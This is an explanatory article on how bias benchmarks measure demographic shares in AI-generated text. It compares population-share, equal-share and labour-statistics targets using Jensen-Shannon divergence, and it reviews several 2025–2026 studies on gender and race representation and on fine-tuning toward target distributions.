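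Half of the prompts did not mention demographics. To these, the models usually responded with a character's gender but hardly ever their race, religion or sexual orientation. The other half included an instruction to state all four, without suggesting any values. Most of the results come from the second kind, so they do not show what the models write when nobody asks for these details.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

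AP-Bench measures the distance between a model's shares and the target shares by *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. With q for a group's share of the model's characters and P for its target share, the first step is to find the midpoint, M = ½(q + P). The divergence is then

JSD = ½ Σ q log₂(q/M) + ½ Σ P log₂(P/M)

where the sums run over all groups, and a share of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no group in common.

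Suppose 90% of a country's people belong to a large group and 10% to a small one, and a model puts every character in the large group. The midpoint between the population's shares and the model's is 95% and 5%. The first sum is log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074, and the second is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) = 0.030. Half their total is 0.05. The table compares this model with two others.

| Model's characters | Divergence from population shares (90% and 10%) | Divergence from equal shares |
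|---|---|---|
| All from the large group | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Half from each group | 0.15 | 0 |
| All from the small group | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The first model is the best of the three when the target is population shares, but it ties for last when the target is equal shares. Under the equal-shares target, a model that leaves out a tenth of the population also scores the same as one that leaves out nine tenths.

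### The same outputs under two targets

A *cell* in AP-Bench is a set of up to 30 outputs for one model, attribute, place, role and format. Zheng and colleagues scored 228 cells for each model, first against population shares and then against equal shares for all categories. They left gender out of the main score because the population figures record sex rather than gender. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest values among the six models.

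| Attribute | Divergence from population shares | Average change in a cell under equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 0.380 to 0.599 | 0.135 to 0.217 |
| Religion | 0.231 to 0.344 | 0.287 to 0.410 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.776 to 0.933 | 0.411 to 0.488 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.508 to 0.606 | 0.279 to 0.355 |

Sampling error cannot explain divergences this large, since a model that matched the population exactly would score only about 0.03. The figures for sexual orientation are especially high. Straight people make up 94% to 98% of the population in the surveys that supply the targets, so Claude Sonnet 5's average of 0.933 means that hardly any of its characters were straight. Asking a model to state a character's orientation may suggest that the orientation is unusual.

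Replacing the target changed individual cells by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, but it lowered the models' overall scores by only 0.04 to 0.07, because some cells improved and others got worse.

| Hypothetical cell | Divergence from population shares | Divergence from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Every Egyptian character is Muslim | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Every US character is bisexual | 0.90 | 0.55 |

About 95% of Egyptians are Muslim, so the first cell nearly matches the population. But the benchmark has seven religious categories for Egypt, so equal shares would require a seventh of the characters to be Buddhist and another seventh Hindu. The second cell matches both targets poorly, but it is closer to equal shares, which require fewer straight characters. The two scores change by an average of 0.51, but in opposite directions, so their average rises by only 0.16. An evaluator who compared only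 the overall scores would therefore miss most of the effect.

The choice of target also affects which cells pass. Zheng and colleagues tested three tolerances, passing every cell with a divergence of at most 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Depending on the model and the tolerance, 12.8% to 40.0% of the cells, weighted as in the main score, passed under one target and failed under the other. Zheng and colleagues use these tolerances only to show how sensitive the pass-or-fail results are, not as standards of fairness.

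The ranking of the models was much more stable. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to both targets, and only Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max changed position, swapping the last two places. For someone who only wants to choose among these six models, the target matters less than the changes in individual cells might suggest.

Zheng and colleagues also tried targets that mixed population shares and equal shares in different proportions. Every model's score was lowest when equal shares made up 60% to 70% of the mixture. Nobody has argued for such a target, and it would be a mistake to adopt it only because the models fit it best.

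Another comparison used labour statistics as the target. On US stories from prompts that did not mention gender, all six models were farther from the workforce shares than from the population shares, but only by 0.03 to 0.06 when averaged over the six roles. Single roles changed more, by 0.14 to 0.17 on average, but the increases and decreases partly cancelled out. For example, if every nurse and every engineer in a model's stories is a woman, both roles are equally far from the population shares, but the nurses are close to the workforce shares and the engineers are far from them.

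### Opposite findings about one model

Two other studies compared models with both equal shares and labour statistics, and reached opposite conclusions. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as deviation from whichever distribution the user wants. They took the shares of women and men in 225 occupations from US labour statistics and tested five *autoregressive* models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They measured deviation by

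½ Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is a gender's desired share and q its share according to the model. All five models scored 0.002 or less against equal shares and between 0.116 and 0.123 against the labour statistics. Shrestha and Srinivasan conclude that the models are unbiased by the first standard and notably biased by the second.

These are essentially the same finding. If a model gives every occupation an almost even split, it is about as far from the labour statistics as an even split is. For dental assistants, 92% of whom are women, that distance is 0.21.

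Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, asked four models for the gender of a person in a given occupation and counted the written answers. They used 100 differently worded prompts for each of 14 US and 25 UK occupations. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the observed and target shares, which for two genders equals the difference in the share of women. Three of the models were closer to the real shares than to equal ones in both countries. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model.

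Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta released in 2024.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, US occupations | Sentence probabilities | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from equal shares | 0.0008 | 0.356 |
| Deviation from labour statistics | 0.118 | 0.131 |

The two columns use different measures and different sets of occupations, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a deviation of 0.0008 from equal shares is only about 3 percentage points from an even split, while the generated answers were on average 36 points from even, so a typical occupation was about 86% one gender. The different sets of occupations can hardly explain a gap that large.

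A likelier explanation is the way Shrestha and Srinivasan turn sentences into shares. They took pairs of sentences such as "My brother works as an electrician" and "My sister works as an electrician" and recorded the model's *loss* on each, which is lower for a more probable sentence. The share of women in an occupation is then

Σ_f exp(−loss) / [Σ_f exp(−loss) + Σ_m exp(−loss)]

where the sums run over the sentences with female words (f) and male words (m).

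Loss is normally averaged over the tokens in a sentence, which shrinks the difference between two sentences that differ in only one word. Suppose the sentence about the brother is four times as probable as the one about the sister, and each has eight tokens. A model that had to produce one of them would produce the one about the brother 80% of the time. Averaging over tokens reduces the ratio from 4 to 4^(1/8), or about 1.19, which gives men a share of 54%. If the first sentence were 100 times as probable, the model would produce it 99% of the time, but men's share would still be only 64%. If Shrestha and Srinivasan averaged the loss this way, their method would report a nearly even split for almost any model.

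The effect of the target also depends on how the model's answers are measured. Jiang and colleagues also measured the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to "Male" and "Female" as the first token of its answer. By this measure, its error for US occupations was 0.23 against real shares and 0.26 against equal shares, a much smaller difference than in its written answers.

Zheng and colleagues found that asking a model to state a character's gender can change which gender it chooses. In an experiment with fictional nurses, engineers and chief executives in four places, 78.9% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's characters were women when the prompt did not mention demographics. The share was 47.8% when the prompt told the model to state the character's gender, and 67.2% when it also asked for race, religion and sexual orientation. An evaluator who used only the second prompt would think the model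 portrays women and men almost equally often.

For invented characters, each group's share in generated text is better evidence than sentence probabilities, because readers see only the text the model writes. Ideally, the evaluator would generate the same kind of text that users request. Sentence probabilities take less compute and have no sampling error, but before relying on them an evaluator should check that they predict what the model writes.

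### One occupation under both targets

According to the statistics that Jiang and colleagues use, 21% of US software developers are women. In the example they report, women made up 8% of the developers in a model's answers before further training. The share fell to 0% after direct preference optimization, a common method of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows both results recomputed against equal shares, along with a hypothetical model.

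| Women among the model's developers | Error against labour statistics | Error against equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, before training | 13 points | 42 points |
| 0%, after preference training | 21 points | 50 points |
| 34%, hypothetical | 13 points | 16 points |

Measured against labour statistics, the first and third models have errors of the same size, although only the first underrepresents women relative to their share of the profession. Evaluators who use workforce shares should therefore report the direction of each error as well as its size.

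### Training models towards a target

Both teams also trained models to match each target. Shrestha and Srinivasan penalized the distance between the shares computed from a model's sentence probabilities and the target shares. They trained the Llama models this way, as well as BERT models, an older kind that predicts missing words. Jiang and colleagues added a hidden first step in which the model picks a marker for "male" or "female" with the target probability, then trained the model to write an answer that fits the marker.

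| Model and what was measured | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, sentence probabilities | Equal shares | 0.096 | 0.0004 |
| BERT-base, sentence probabilities | Labour statistics | 0.136 | 0.045 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentence probabilities | Labour statistics | 0.118 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers about US occupations | Equal shares | 0.356 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers about US occupations | Labour statistics | 0.131 | 0.108 |
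| Llama-3.1-8B, stories about US occupations | Equal shares | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stories about US occupations | Labour statistics | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Equal shares are the easier target to learn because the right answer is 50% for every occupation. A model has to learn a different share for each occupation to match labour statistics. Shrestha and Srinivasan tested on occupations that were absent from the training data, so their models had to infer the shares.

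They did not train the Llama models towards equal shares, because the models already met that target when measured by sentence probabilities. Jiang and colleagues found a large error against equal shares in the same 8B model and removed about three quarters of it. A developer who relied on the sentence probabilities would have seen no reason to correct the model.

In the most discouraging result, the training that worked for direct answers made almost no difference when the prompt asked for a story about a day in the life of someone with the occupation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. A developer who tested only the direct question could conclude that the training had worked even though the stories had barely changed.

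Simpler methods did worse. Telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the desired percentages in the prompt reduced its error against equal shares from 0.356 to 0.237 but increased its error against labour statistics from 0.131 to 0.229. This is not very surprising, because each run is independent and the model has no record of how many women it has already written about. Preference training teaches a model to prefer one answer, even though matching a target distribution requires it to keep giving several. After preference training towards equal shares, each of the four models gave every person in an occupation the same gender, which produced an error of 0.500, the largest possible.

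A model cannot satisfy both targets when they differ. If it matches the labour statistics for software developers exactly, it will be 29 points from equal shares. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of target to the developer and warn that real-world shares can reinforce existing inequalities. Shrestha and Srinivasan ask for a justification of the choice in each case.

### Uniform shifts and exaggerated stereotypes

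A single error figure also cannot show whether a model favours one group everywhere or exaggerates the differences between occupations. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) separated these two patterns in *Generating the Modal Worker*, the largest of these studies. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, all now older models, generate more than 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 US occupations, and compared the profiles with 2023 labour statistics.

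For each group, they fitted a curve that predicts its share of the model's profiles from its share of the real workforce. One way to write such a curve is

logit(q) = a + β [logit(p) − logit(p̃)]

where q is the group's share of the profiles, p its share of the workers, and p̃ its median share across the occupations. The logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If a equals logit(p̃), there is no uniform *shift* at the median, and a higher or lower value means that the model over- or underrepresents the group there. The slope, β, measures *exaggeration*. A slope of 1 preserves the real differences between occupations, and a higher slope enlarges them.

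The table shows three hypothetical models, assuming that the median occupation has 50% women.

| Women among real workers | Shift only (odds doubled) | Exaggeration only (β = 2) | No differences (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 6% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% | 50% |

All four models exaggerated gender differences, usually giving each occupation one dominant gender. For race, van der Linden and colleagues found that White people's share was on average 31 percentage points below the labour statistics and Black people's 9 points below, while Hispanic people's share was 17 points above and Asian people's 12 points above. Exaggeration added to these shifts in some jobs. For example, nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, and Black workers almost disappeared from many occupations.

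Part of the racial difference may come from labelling. The official categories overlap, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. The models assigned people to more than one category less often than the official statistics do. That could lower several groups' shares even if the models portrayed the same people, but it would not explain why Hispanic and Asian people were overrepresented.

A different target would change both parts of this analysis. Suppose 75% of the workers in an occupation are White and a model's share is 44%. White people are then underrepresented by 31 points relative to the labour statistics, but overrepresented by 19 points if each of the four groups should have 25%. The ideal slope also changes, from 1 with labour statistics to 0 with population shares or equal shares, because those are the same for every occupation. A model with a slope of 0.5 makes occupations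 less segregated than they really are, which van der Linden and colleagues would class as reducing stereotypes. Under either of the other two targets, it still links gender to occupation too strongly.

### What matching shares leave unmeasured

A model can match any of these targets and still describe women and men in stereotyped ways, as in the career plans that Hossain and colleagues had a model write. Zheng and colleagues point out that its characters may also be alike. For example, if half of the 30 chief executives in a model's stories are women, the characters could still be 15 copies of one woman and 15 of one man.

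Matching shares also do not guarantee that a model writes about each group equally well. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) proves that a model can have exactly the right shares and a given overall distance from the target text while being much farther from it for one group than for another. In the paper's numerical example, two groups each make up half of the data, and several models have the same overall divergence from the target, 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. One model fits both groups about equally well, while another has a divergence of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. Both average 1, so neither the shares nor the overall score can distinguish them.

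Vérine and colleagues looked for the same problem in real models, using Wikipedia biographies, about a quarter of which are about women. They had small Llama and Gemma models write biographies, then discarded surplus texts until the shares of women and men matched those in the data. They measured *precision*, the proportion of a model's texts that resemble real biographies, and *recall*, the proportion of real biographies that fall within the range of what the model writes. Low recall for women would mean that the model covers only a few of the kinds of lives described in women's biographies. Substantial differences between women and men remained after the shares matched.

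Their alternative, *equalized generative treatment*, requires the divergence between the model's text and the target text to be similar for every group. They train the model to reduce whichever group's divergence is currently highest. This made image and text models fairer by the new criterion while keeping their overall performance competitive. However, the model's overall quality then depends on the group that is hardest to model.

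This gives an evaluator with goal text another reason to report each group's test divergence separately. But the criterion doesn't test whether the goal text is itself fair, so a model can satisfy it by reproducing unfair text.
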